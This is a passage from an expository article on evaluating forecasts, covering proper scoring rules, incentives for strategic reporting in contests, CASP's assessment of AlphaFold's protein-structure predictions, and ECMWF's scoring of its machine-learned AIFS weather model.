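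A *skill score* is the fraction by which a forecast improves on the baseline's score, so the team's ranked probability skill score (RPSS) is 1 − 0.765/1.2 = 0.36. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, climatology has 0, and a forecast worse than climatology has negative skill. If the week had fallen in the coldest fifth, the same forecast would have scored 1.765, with a skill of −0.47.

One week's skill is therefore weak evidence of how well the team forecasts. If the team's five probabilities were exactly right and it made the same forecast for many such weeks, its score would average 0.735, against 0.80 for climatology, a skill of only 0.08.

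ECMWF instead uses a Brier skill score for the Madden–Julian Oscillation, an eastward-moving pattern of tropical cloud and rain. The pattern's phases have no natural ranking from low to high, especially since one category is "inactive".

### A trap in skill scores

Gneiting and Raftery warn that a skill score is generally improper even when it is built from a proper score, because the formula divides by the baseline's score, which depends on what happened.

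Suppose it rains on 10 percent of days, and a forecaster believes that tomorrow's chance is 30 percent. The baseline forecast of 10 percent has a Brier score of 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it stays dry. If the judges compute a skill score for each day separately and then average them, her squared errors on dry days count 81 times as much as those on wet days. She then maximizes her expected score by reporting about 0.5 percent instead of the 30 percent she believes.

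The judges can largely remove this incentive by adding up the forecaster's and the baseline's scores separately over the whole period, then dividing once. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of dishonest reports under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. ECMWF calculates skill scores for a whole competition period from such totals rather than averaging the weekly skill scores.

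### Why a calibrated forecast can be useless

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days for which she says 30 percent, on 80 percent of the days for which she says 80, and so on. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that such forecasts are not difficult to produce if they don't have to contain any information. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, anyone can be well calibrated by saying "30 percent" every morning, but that forecast doesn't help a farmer decide which day to cut hay.

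Murphy found a way to separate the two qualities within the Brier score. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. For group k, let n_k be the number of forecasts, f_k the stated probability and o_k the fraction of them that the event followed. Let N be the total number of forecasts and o the overall frequency of the event. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

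The first sum, reliability, measures miscalibration, so despite its name a smaller value is better. The subtracted sum, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates days with a high chance of rain from days with a low one. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the weather.

If it rains on 30 of 100 days, the uncertainty term is 0.21. Anna forecasts 30 percent every day. Her reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so she scores 0.21. Bea forecasts 10 percent on 60 days, of which 6 are wet, and 60 percent on the other 40, of which 24 are wet. She is also perfectly calibrated, and her resolution is 0.06, so she scores 0.15. Carl sorts the days into the same two groups as Bea but forecasts 0 and 90 percent. He is overconfident, which gives him a reliability term of 0.042 and a score of 0.192.

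Carl still beats Anna, and his mistake is easier to repair. Someone who knows his record could read his "90" as 60 and his "0" as 10, and would then have Bea's forecasts. This works only if Carl keeps making the same mistakes. Anna's forecasts can't be improved this way. Zhu and Ebert make the general point that statistical correction can fix reliability afterwards, but not resolution.

Brier published a real case of this sort. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had given a chance of 80 percent or more, and 7 percent of the time when the forecaster had given less than 20 percent. The forecasts plainly contained information, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

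### Prizes for first place

The proof that the Brier score rewards honest forecasts assumes that the forecaster wants the best expected score. A proper score does not guarantee honesty from a forecaster who wants to finish first instead.

Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters competing for a prize that goes to the better score. One believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and the other believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has a probability of 0.8. Exaggerating worsens her expected score but, by her own estimate, quadruples her chance of the prize.

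People do this in real contests. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 American college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". The probabilities he submitted therefore can't be taken as his honest beliefs about the games.

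The distortion can also be a slight shift rather than a move towards the extremes. Suppose three forecasters all know that a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest guess wins. If they all give the honest average, 0.5, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one guesses slightly lower while the others stay at 0.5, she wins almost half the time.

Changing the formula can't fully fix this. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes, it can't make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy. For a fixed set of events, such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to her report won't affect her chances of winning.

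Their remedy is a lottery. Let R be a proper score between 0 and 1 with higher values better, such as one minus the Brier score. For a single event with n entrants, entrant i wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n)(R_i − average R of the other entrants).

Each entrant starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with how well they score relative to the others. An entrant can't affect the others' scores, so she can raise her chance only by raising her own expected score, which she does by forecasting honestly. With several events, the organisers average each entrant's chances across the events before drawing the winner.

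With this lottery, however, the best forecaster will often lose. If the true probability in the example above is 0.8 and both entrants are honest, the more accurate one has only a 50.5 percent chance of winning. In a field of 100, nobody can have more than a 2 percent chance, because the formula never exceeds 2/n.

A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows, but the number needed may be very large. If two forecasters say 0.8 and 0.9 about events with a true probability of 0.8, the better one would need about 27,000 events to have a 95 percent chance of the prize. An ordinary ranking by Brier score would need about 170 if both stayed honest. The guarantee of honesty also requires entrants to treat the events as independent, but some events, such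 as the weather in neighbouring towns, are not.

Neither lottery can use the logarithmic score, because its penalties have no limit.

Organisers could also pay every entrant according to a proper score and have no winner, but they would lose much of the publicity that contests depend on. Witkowski and colleagues doubt that the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars for predicting film ratings, would have attracted as much attention if it had paid everyone a small amount.

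Some organisers may not mind the exaggeration. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a simple average of strategic forecasts can be more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They reply that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can use honest reports. Even an accurate average does little to help someone decide whether to trust one particular model.

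The AI Weather Quest ranks its teams publicly every week, so a team that wants to top a single week's table has some reason to exaggerate its confidence. It has less reason to do so over a whole competition period, because exaggeration that wins one week will usually lower the team's score in others. ECMWF requires forecasts from the same model in each of the period's 13 weeks.

### Judging forecasters only after disasters

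Few people check a flood forecast for a day when nothing flooded, but if judges look only at the occasions when disaster struck, a forecaster does best by always predicting disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) introduces this problem with the case of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

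Suppose a forecaster believes each day that the chance of a flood is 5 percent, and she is right. Her honest forecasts average a Brier score of 0.0475 over all days, while a rival who gives a flood a 100 percent chance every day averages 0.95. On days with a flood, however, she scores 0.9025 and the rival scores a perfect zero.

Lerch and colleagues used a simulation to show that the effect doesn't require such a crude rival. They drew 10,000 values from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each value was the sum of a part that a good forecaster could know and a larger part that nobody could. The "perfect" forecaster knew the first part of each value, the "unconditional" forecaster knew only the bell curve, and the "extremist" added 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

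| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist has by far the worst scores across all cases but the best scores on the cases with the highest 5 percent of outcomes. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is strictly proper here, but it stops being proper once somebody selects cases by their outcome. The effect fades when the predictable part of the outcome is large, because a good forecaster then predicts most of the extremes.

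They found the same reversal in real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. Across all quarters, a model whose settings could change over time beat a simpler one with fixed settings, with a CRPS of 0.292 against 0.330 for current-quarter forecasts. When they kept only the roughly 10 percent of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model did slightly better, 0.654 to 0.659. For inflation, the selection made all four models they tested seem better at predicting a year ahead than at predicting the current quarter, which is absurd.

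*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives a low-stakes example, in which a shop sells out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether its demand forecast was any good. If the shop checks only the days when it sells out, even a well-calibrated forecast will look too low.

The basic remedy is to score every case, including those where nothing happened. Judges may still group cases by forecast, for example to check how often a flood followed when the forecast chance was above 50 percent. This doesn't favour false alarms, because the group includes them too.

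Judges who care mainly about extremes can use a threshold-weighted CRPS, which multiplies the squared difference inside the integral by a weight w(z), for example 1 for water levels above the flood mark and 0 below it. Because the weight depends on the threshold z and not on what happened, a forecaster who gives floods a high probability gets a worse score on every day without a flood. In the simulation, this score restored the correct ranking, with 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist.

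Those first two numbers are very close, and weighting has limited value. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at telling a good forecast from a worse one. With very high thresholds, they could even mislead. If the sample contains no flood, the forecaster who gave floods the lowest probability gets the best weighted score, even if that probability was dangerously low. Only more cases can fix this, and rare events can require many. Lerch and colleagues also see no obvious way to adapt the scores for single-number forecasts, so forecasters have to state probabilities to benefit from the weighting.

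### Forecasters with other interests

These results all concern a forecaster who cares about the score, and people usually have other interests as well. Developers can build something like the aim of scoring well into a statistical model by fitting it to minimise a strictly proper score. Gneiting and Raftery note that with enough data, this leads to the true parameter values if the model has the right form.

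Suppose a flood forecaster believes the chance of a flood is p, but fears blame for a missed flood more than complaints about a false alarm. If she values the peace of mind from each unit of stated probability at b points of Brier score, her best report is p + b/2. With b = 0.2, she will say 40 percent when she believes 30. Her expected score worsens by only 0.01, because squared error penalizes small lies very little.

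The Brier score still measures her forecasts correctly. Over a few hundred forecasts, floods would occur on about 30 percent of the days when she said 40 percent, and users could correct for the difference. They would have much more trouble with a forecaster who is honest about ordinary days and lies only about the few that matter to him, because those few would barely change his average score. If he doesn't care about his score at all, no scoring rule gives him a reason to tell the truth.

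## Testing AlphaFold at CASP

DeepMind entered CASP because it wanted a good score, so CASP hardly faced the problem of forecasters who don't care about their scores. But in 2020 one group's predictions were so accurate that an assessor raised the possibility of cheating, and the assessors wanted evidence that didn't depend on the score.

### How GDT_TS works

CASP's main score for single proteins is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and looks at one particular carbon atom in each amino acid. It counts the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, and averages the four percentages:

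GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, somewhat less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. If a prediction places 60 percent of the atoms within 1 Å, 80 percent within 2 Å, 95 percent within 4 Å and 100 percent within 8 Å, its GDT_TS is the average of these four percentages, 83.75.

The older measure, root-mean-square deviation, squares the distances before averaging them, so a few large errors can dominate the result. Suppose a prediction of a 100-residue protein (a residue is one amino acid in the chain) places 90 residues within half an ångström but has a loose tail of 10 residues that are 20 Å off. Its root-mean-square deviation is 6.3 Å. A useless prediction that is off by 6.3 Å at every residue has the same deviation. With a single overlay, GDT_TS is 90 for the first prediction and 25 for the second.

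*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough guide to the scale. A prediction that scores around 20 is largely random, while one that scores around 50 has the chain following the right overall path. By 70 the structure is accurate both overall and locally, and above 80 more and more of the details are right. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a structure built from experimental data.

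GDT_TS ignores the side chains, which stick out from the protein's backbone and do much of its chemistry. It also gives credit for atoms that are several ångströms out of place, an error that would matter to someone designing a drug. Assessors therefore also use a stricter version, GDT_HA, with cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If the example prediction had 30 percent of its atoms within 0.5 Å, its GDT_HA would be 66.25.

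### The results of 2018 and 2020

In CASP's first round, in 1994, predictions for proteins with no known relatives were essentially random, and after the second round the New York Times ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Lupas and colleagues write that overall progress largely stalled from the fifth round, in 2002, until the twelfth, in 2016.

In 2018 the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60. The leading groups used neural networks to predict the distances between pairs of residues, then looked for a shape that fitted those distances. DeepMind, a newcomer, came first with the original AlphaFold. Its lead was unusually large for CASP, but it had the best prediction in only about a third of the 114 cases that Lupas and colleagues compared.

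In the 2020 round, 97 research groups tested 215 methods, according to *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). Laboratories supplied 52 structures of proteins and complexes in time for the assessment. The organisers divided these into 96 units, because a prediction can get the individual parts of a large protein right but misplace them relative to each other. They sorted the units into four classes by how much help a predictor could get from related structures.

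AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4. Its average was about 88, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, because a few poor scores pulled it down. Another group beat it on only four targets.

The hardest class contained proteins with no detectable relatives of known structure. The best prediction scored above 90 for about 30 percent of these targets and 80 or more for 75 percent. AlphaFold 2 made nearly all of these best predictions. Lupas and colleagues put the second-best predictions for the hardest targets below 60, so AlphaFold 2 got most of the details right while its nearest rivals got only the overall shape.

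The rivals had also improved by 2020, when the best automatic servers, none of them DeepMind's, did about as well as the best of all groups had done in 2018. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* compares the groups by Z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a group's results lie above the average. AlphaFold 2's Z-score was two to three times the next group's, depending on the class of target.

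### When the measured structure may be wrong

No prediction is likely to score 100, because measured structures contain errors too. Scores for the easiest targets had levelled off at about 90 in earlier rounds, and the organisers took this as the approximate limit. In 2020, about two-thirds of the 96 targets had a prediction that scored above 90, and the organisers called these predictions competitive with experiment.

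That limit was only an estimate, and the trend for the easiest targets in 2020 was about 95, well above it. Lupas and colleagues are not quite consistent about the limit either. Their guide to the scale puts experimental accuracy at 95, but they describe AlphaFold 2's median of 92.4 as within the range of experimental structures. Comparing independent measurements of the same protein would set the limit more directly.

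Until 2020, when a prediction disagreed with the measurement, assessors could usually assume that the prediction was wrong, but now they had to investigate the cause. Daniel Rigden, one of the assessors, looked at seven targets for which the best predictions differed from the measurements over short stretches. Of the 105 residues involved, 64 lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. The neighbours had probably pushed them into positions that they wouldn't take in a living cell, and the predictors knew nothing about the crystal.

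Three other targets came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique for measuring proteins in solution. Predictions for two of them scored very low. Gaetano Montelione's group found that one of these two proteins moves between several shapes, so the best predictions may have matched one of those shapes. For the other, the best predictions fitted some of the raw NMR data better than the laboratory's own structure did.

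One laboratory used a prediction to correct a mistake in its measured structure. The correction depended on which of two prolines (a type of amino acid) was in an arrangement that only about one in 15 prolines adopt. AlphaFold 2 could hardly have succeeded by getting only the rough outline right.

But it would be dangerous to excuse every low score this way. Hard targets also tended to have poorer experimental data, so the slightly lower scores on them could reflect weaknesses in AlphaFold 2, in the measurements or in both. Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not separate these causes. Assessors who doubt an experimental structure need evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as the raw experimental data.

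### A structure that nobody had solved

In August 2020 the organisers and assessors met online to discuss group 427's predictions. The assessors later learned that the group was DeepMind. Nick Grishin, who judged the hardest targets, said that either the group was close to solving the folding problem or "they cheated somehow".

Luck could not explain such a large lead on nearly every target. To cheat, the group would have needed unpublished structures from many of the 39 laboratories, in 15 countries, that supplied targets. That seems very unlikely, but Andrei Lupas, another assessor, had a way to rule out cheating. His laboratory at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen had been trying for almost a decade to solve the structure of a membrane receptor from the single-celled organism *Archaeoglobus fulgidus*. Because the laboratory had not solved the structure, it had good reason to think that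 nobody could leak it.

The laboratory did have X-ray data. A crystal scatters an X-ray beam into thousands of spots, and each spot comes from a wave with a certain strength and a certain phase, meaning where its peaks fall. The detector records only the strength. To calculate the density of electrons at a point x in the crystal, a crystallographer needs both:

ρ(x) = (1/V) Σ |F(h)| cos(2π h·x − φ(h)).

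Here V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, h labels the spots, |F(h)| is the strength of each wave and φ(h) is its missing phase. Without the phases, she can't turn the measurements into a picture of the protein.

In a technique called molecular replacement, a crystallographer calculates the phases from a model of the protein. She first finds the position in the crystal where the model best accounts for the measured spots, then combines the phases it gives with the spots' measured strengths to make a map. If the model is nearly right, the map shows details that the model lacked, and she can use them to improve it and repeat the process. If the model is badly wrong, the phases are wrong too, and she can't use the map to correct it.

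The Lupas laboratory's receptor became target T1100, and AlphaFold 2's predictions made its structure easy to solve. They scored around 80 on GDT_TS, while the next-best groups scored around 55. Those groups' models had the right overall shape but too many local errors to work well.

*AlphaFold two years on* gives a rule of thumb that helps explain the difference. Molecular replacement typically works if the model's root-mean-square deviation is below 1.5 Å, and may work if half of the atoms are within about 2 Å. A GDT_TS of 80 means the four percentages add up to 320. The 4 and 8 Å cutoffs can contribute at most 200, so the 1 and 2 Å cutoffs must contribute at least 120. Atoms within 1 Å are also within 2 Å, so at least 60 percent of the atoms must lie within 2 Å. A score of 55 guarantees this for only 10 percent of the atoms.

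This check is stronger than a score, mainly because no answer existed that could have been copied. Molecular replacement also tests the prediction directly against the laboratory's measurements, whereas GDT_TS compares it with a model the laboratory built by interpreting those measurements. Finally, the check shows whether experimenters can use the prediction in their work, which is easier to interpret than a 25-point gap in scores.

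One weakness of this test is that a map made with phases from a model tends to resemble the model, including its mistakes. Crystallographers guard against this by also using held-out data. They leave a small share of the measured spots out of the refinement and check whether the finished structure predicts them. Lupas was both a judge and the supplier of the target, but he had little room for favouritism because the outcome depended on whether the model helped to explain thousands of measurements.

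Success on a single protein could still be a fluke, so later tests on many more were important. Randy Read and colleagues tried to solve the crystal structures from the 2020 round using the predictions. *Crystal structure of the monocupin ring-cleaving dioxygenase 5-nitrosalicylate 1,2-dioxygenase from Bradyrhizobium sp* reports a similar exercise by McCoy and coworkers, who solved 31 of 34 structures with AlphaFold 2's models. An AlphaFold 2 model also solved the structure of the protein in the paper's title, after models based on related proteins had failed.

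*AlphaFold two years on* describes a larger test by Terwilliger and colleagues. They took 215 recent structures for which the original laboratories had obtained the phases by experiment. That is laborious, so molecular replacement with the models then available had probably failed. Molecular replacement with AlphaFold models worked for 208 of the 215, and automatic refinement then produced a high-quality structure for 87 percent. The test covered far more proteins than a CASP round, and the sample was probably harder than average, but it wasn't a contest with sealed predictions, since laboratories had already solved the structures.

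### How well AlphaFold estimates its own errors

Most people who use AlphaFold look up proteins whose structures nobody has measured. They can't calculate GDT_TS, and they can't try molecular replacement without a crystal, so they have to rely on the program's own estimate of how accurate each part of the predicted structure is.

CASP requires entrants to estimate the error for every atom in every structure they submit. For AlphaFold 2, the assessors compared the estimated and actual errors of the carbon atoms that GDT_TS uses. The agreement averaged 0.91 for its 2020 predictions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of its less accurate estimates were for targets whose measured structures were in doubt, such as the NMR targets, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between estimated and actual errors may be a useful warning about the experiment.

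Users normally see the estimate as a number called pLDDT, the program's prediction of a score called lDDT. lDDT measures whether each residue is the right distance from the atoms around it, without laying one structure over another. A user can trust the regions with a high pLDDT and ignore or re-examine the rest. The same network produces the structure and the estimate, so users would have little reason to believe the estimate if assessors hadn't compared it with measured structures.

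In 2020 CASP also found that people can judge a superior model badly when they have no experimental structures to check it against. Early in the pandemic, its participants predicted the structures of ten proteins from the Covid-19 virus that were especially hard to model. Specialists in estimating accuracy then tried to identify the most accurate predictions, but they agreed little. When laboratories later determined the structures of two of the proteins, AlphaFold's predictions were by far the most accurate. Only one of the specialists' methods had ranked an AlphaFold prediction first, and for only one protein.

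The same kinds of method had looked useful in CASP's regular tests, where the best of them typically chose a model within about 10 points of the best available. Many of them favour models that resemble the others. This is sensible when the models are of similar quality, but it fails when one is far better than the rest and therefore unlike them. AlphaFold's models were probably too different from the others for these methods to recognise their quality. In 2022 CASP stopped assessing outside estimates for single proteins because the model builders' own estimates had become more reliable.

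The estimates are less reliable where proteins touch each other. In the 2022 round, on a scale from 0 to 1, the best methods' estimates for complexes were off by less than 0.1 on average in the core of a protein, but by 0.16 at the interfaces. The interfaces matter most for judging whether an antibody will bind.

Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*. They convert AlphaFold's interface scores into probabilities that the interface exceeds a given quality threshold, and report that these probabilities are well calibrated. Their method, isotonic regression, fits a curve from raw scores to observed success rates, and the curve never assigns a lower probability to a higher score. As with Carl's rain forecasts, this can correct overconfidence but adds no new information.

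### What the next rounds found

DeepMind did not enter the 2022 round. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2023) reports that all the most successful methods for single proteins were still based on AlphaFold 2. Arne Elofsson's group ran a standard installation of the program on every target to provide a baseline.

The baseline, a standard version of AlphaFold 2, did markedly worse than the best entries. For about a third of the targets, groups that adapted AlphaFold 2 improved on the baseline's GDT_TS by 10 percent or more. They generated many more candidate structures and took more care over the related sequences they gave the program. The organisers asked DeepMind about the gap, and the company ran the targets internally and got results very similar to those of the best entries. The organisers mention these runs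 but left the scores out of their results because the runs were not official CASP predictions.

The round also exposed a weakness that had not shown up in the 2020 sample. AlphaFold 2 uses the sequences of related proteins, and in 2020 its accuracy on the hardest targets hadn't depended on how many were available. DeepMind's larger tests found that accuracy did depend on the number when there were fewer than about 30. In 2022 the lowest score was for a member of a fast-evolving protein family in aphids. It had no detectable relatives outside that family, and the family's own sequences were available only on a specialised website.

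The main success in 2022 was predicting protein complexes. Assessors check which residues touch across the interface between two chains. Precision, p, is the share of predicted contacts that are real, and recall, r, is the share of real contacts that the model predicts. The interface contact score combines them as 2pr/(p + r), so a model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72. The share of complexes with a high-quality model, by either precision or recall, rose from less than 10 percent in 2020 to more than 60 percent in 2022.

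Antibodies were an exception. Eight of the 2022 targets were immune complexes, five of them with a nanobody, a smaller relative of an antibody. Two of the eight were easy because similar complexes were already known. A few groups produced good models for three others, with interface scores of 0.74 to 0.81. The predicted interfaces for the remaining three were the worst of the round, with scores as low as 0.12. The standard version of AlphaFold for complexes failed on all six of the harder targets, probably because an antibody and its target haven't evolved together over millions of years, so their sequences contain few clues about where they touch.

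For RNA, and for small molecules bound to proteins, traditional methods still beat deep learning in 2022.

Scores for single proteins were already close to the limit of measurement and hardly rose in 2024, although the number of poor predictions continued to fall. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that target size was the best remaining predictor of difficulty. Of the 21 units whose best GDT_TS was below 90, only three came from targets of fewer than 500 residues. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released that year, was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2.

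Predictions of protein complexes probably still had room to improve. The median interface contact score was about 0.8, up slightly from 2022, but some of the gain may have come from easier targets. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* calls the problem unsolved because even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy.

Three of the eight immune complexes again had poor scores. The most successful group, kozakovvajda, used AlphaFold extensively alongside a traditional physics-based method that tries many ways of fitting two proteins together. It is unclear how much each method contributed. The MassiveFold team gave participants about 8,000 candidate structures for each of many targets, which helped some of the weaker groups but didn't generally make results more accurate.

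Deep learning overtook traditional methods for small molecules bound to proteins. The organisers ran AlphaFold 3 as a control, and it comfortably beat every competing group. But the proteins were well-known drug targets, with related complexes already in the public archive, and the results still often fell short of experimental accuracy. At least one group made an accurate prediction for almost every target, but most individual methods failed on many targets. A drug company would therefore need a reliable way to tell which prediction to trust.

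The RNA results show why assessors look at more than the overall score. Standard pairings between RNA's building blocks hold its double-helical stretches together, and less regular pairings shape the rest. Predictors got most of the standard pairs right but did very poorly on the irregular ones. For target R1205, the closest model had none of the six irregular pairs observed in the laboratory and included one that wasn't there. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that the archive has far fewer RNA structures than protein structures to train on.

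CASP's 2026 categories focused on these failures. Partway through the season, CASP (2026) had received RNA predictions from 103 groups, slightly more than had predicted single proteins. It also added a test of how well programs estimate their own errors for RNA and for small molecules.

Mao and Yang's Xinhua report announcing the Chinese team's first places in that round gives rankings but no accuracy scores. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and then selects among their structures. It ranked first for immune complexes, both in the first stage, when teams were not told the number of chains, and in the two stages combined.

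The ranking doesn't show whether someone has made real progress on antibodies or one group only failed less often than the others. Meng Xiangfei, one of the team's leaders, also told Xinhua that its models had already made substantive progress in antibody drug screening. That is a claim about usefulness, which a first place at CASP doesn't establish.

### What the 2020 verdict covered

John Moult told the 2020 conference that the structure prediction problem was solved for single protein chains. In their written verdict, the organisers added the word "ordered", which excludes proteins or parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Lupas and colleagues agree that the problem is solved for most proteins, provided that the protein folds and the program can use the databases of known sequences and structures.

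The claim is probably a little conservative for ordinary proteins. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a randomly chosen, newly solved structure would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets.

The 2020 verdict left out much that biologists care about. A protein may change shape when it binds to something or when conditions change, and a single predicted structure can't show this. Until 2022, CASP assumed that each target had one relevant structure. The verdict also didn't cover how a chain folds, and progress on complexes that year was small.

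Some scientists objected that AlphaFold 2 hadn't solved the folding problem because nobody understood how it reached its answers. Lupas and colleagues dismiss this as semantics. Kryshtafovych and colleagues take it more seriously, and give an example of how the program differs from a physical simulation. Several targets contained zinc or heme, an iron-bearing molecule. AlphaFold 2 accurately modelled the parts of the protein that hold the zinc or heme, even though its calculation included neither.

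AlphaFold 2 produced the zinc-binding shape without any zinc. This is useful to someone who wants the protein's normal structure, but accuracy on that structure is no evidence that AlphaFold 2 can predict what happens when the zinc is removed.

CASP had also tested DeepMind's submissions rather than a program that anyone could download. DeepMind did not enter AlphaFold 2 as an automatic server, so its team had up to three weeks for each target. At the conference, DeepMind described its methods in less detail than CASP expects, which caused some controversy. It published the full method and extensive code later. The evidence that the predictions were accurate still holds, but the 2022 baseline showed that a biologist who runs the program with its default settings won't always get comparable results.

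The organisers advise that such a biologist can usually stop with AlphaFold's structure if its estimated accuracy is good enough for her purpose. If it isn't, she should generate more candidates before giving up. This advice depends on the accuracy estimates being right, so a fault in them would do more harm than an ordinary error in a structure.

### Blind contests elsewhere in biology

Other contests apply the same format to problems that CASP covers only partly. CAPRI tests predictions of how proteins bind to each other, and assesses CASP's complexes independently of CASP's own judges. *Integrative Modeling in the Age of Machine Learning* reports that CAPRI's rounds 47 to 55 ran from early 2019 to late 2023. It describes how the researchers searched for published information about each complex to guide their predictions, and warns that incorrect information can make the program's predictions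 worse. A good result in this kind of contest therefore reflects the researchers' knowledge as well as their software.

CAMEO takes its targets from the structures that the Protein Data Bank releases each week. Like weather forecasters, it gets new answers regularly, whereas CASP runs only every two years. Another contest, D3R, ran blind tests for small molecules bound to proteins for some years before it closed, and CASP took up the subject in 2022.

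RNA-Puzzles has run blind tests for RNA structures since before CASP had an RNA category. Its organisers limit the number of models each group may submit, and they inspect structures by hand as well as scoring them. In his slides, *RNA Puzzles 2026*, Miao (2026) describes data leakage as a real risk now that programs learn from large archives. He proposes dividing targets into those that a program could have learned from existing data and those unlike anything it has seen. This would also address the problem of related proteins in CASP.

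An RNA contest on Kaggle followed CASP's 2024 round. According to CASP, deep learning methods usually did no better than traditional ones in either contest, contradicting claims that deep learning had solved RNA structure prediction. The Kaggle contest was a code competition, in which entrants submit their programs and the organisers run them on hidden targets. Its results therefore apply to the software itself, without an expert adjusting the settings for each target.

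## Scoring machine-learning weather forecasts

Weather services also need to know how a program performs without an expert adjusting it, because a forecast model has to run several times a day. ECMWF runs two kinds of model side by side. Its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) calculates the weather from the laws of physics, and its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is a neural network trained on records of past weather. AIFS has issued a regular single forecast since 25 February 2025 and an ensemble of 51 forecasts since 1 July 2025.

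### From training to service

AIFS learned from *analyses*, which are best estimates of the state of the atmosphere at one moment. A weather service makes an analysis by combining observations with a physics model. ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, is a set of analyses for past years, all made with one fixed system.

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. The first used ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022 to train the network to predict the atmosphere's state six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. The second used the analyses from ECMWF's daily forecasting for 2016 to 2022 and trained the network to build on its own predictions for up to 72 hours. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, which one graphics processor completes in about two and a half minutes.

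The model's training data stopped at 2022, so ECMWF could test it on 2023. This kind of test is called a *hindcast*, a forecast of past events by a model that was not given data from that period. Hindcasts are quick because nobody has to wait for the weather, and public benchmarks such as WeatherBench 2 let developers compare models on the same past weather. But as with any public test, developers can rerun a hindcast until the score improves.

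A hindcast can also give a model better initial conditions than any forecaster had at the time. According to Bröcker and colleagues, early studies typically started the AI models from ERA5, which is not available in real time. In 2024 Zied Ben Bouallègue and colleagues removed this advantage by starting Huawei's Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physics-based model from the same conditions. Moldovan and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that AI models make useful predictions of extreme events but smooth out the weather at longer range.

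ECMWF ran AIFS four times a day from October 2023 and published the results, producing roughly 2,000 forecasts before the model entered regular service. These were blind predictions, and anyone could keep a copy.

However, when the model entered service in February 2025, version 1.0 replaced version 0.2.1, which had been running in public. The new version had a fault in its rain forecasts, which ECMWF corrected in August with version 1.1. A long trial is weaker evidence for a model if its makers retrain it afterward.

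### How to read a scorecard

ECMWF compares versions of a model on a scorecard, a large grid of coloured cells. Its *Scorecard* for AIFS Single version 2, produced in May 2026, compares it with version 1.1 using 180 forecasts from each, made twice a day from 1 January to 31 March 2026.

| Part | What the scorecard contains |
|---|---|
| Variables | The height of five pressure surfaces, with temperature and wind at each; sea-level pressure; temperature, dew point, wind and rain near the ground |
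| Regions | 11, including the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, Europe and the Arctic |
| Lead times | One to ten days ahead, in steps of one day |
| Scores | Root-mean-square error; correlation with the observed departures from normal (a special score replaces it for rain); forecast activity |
| Truth | Analyses in the upper half, observations in the lower half |
| Colours for accuracy | Blue where the new version is better, red where it is worse |
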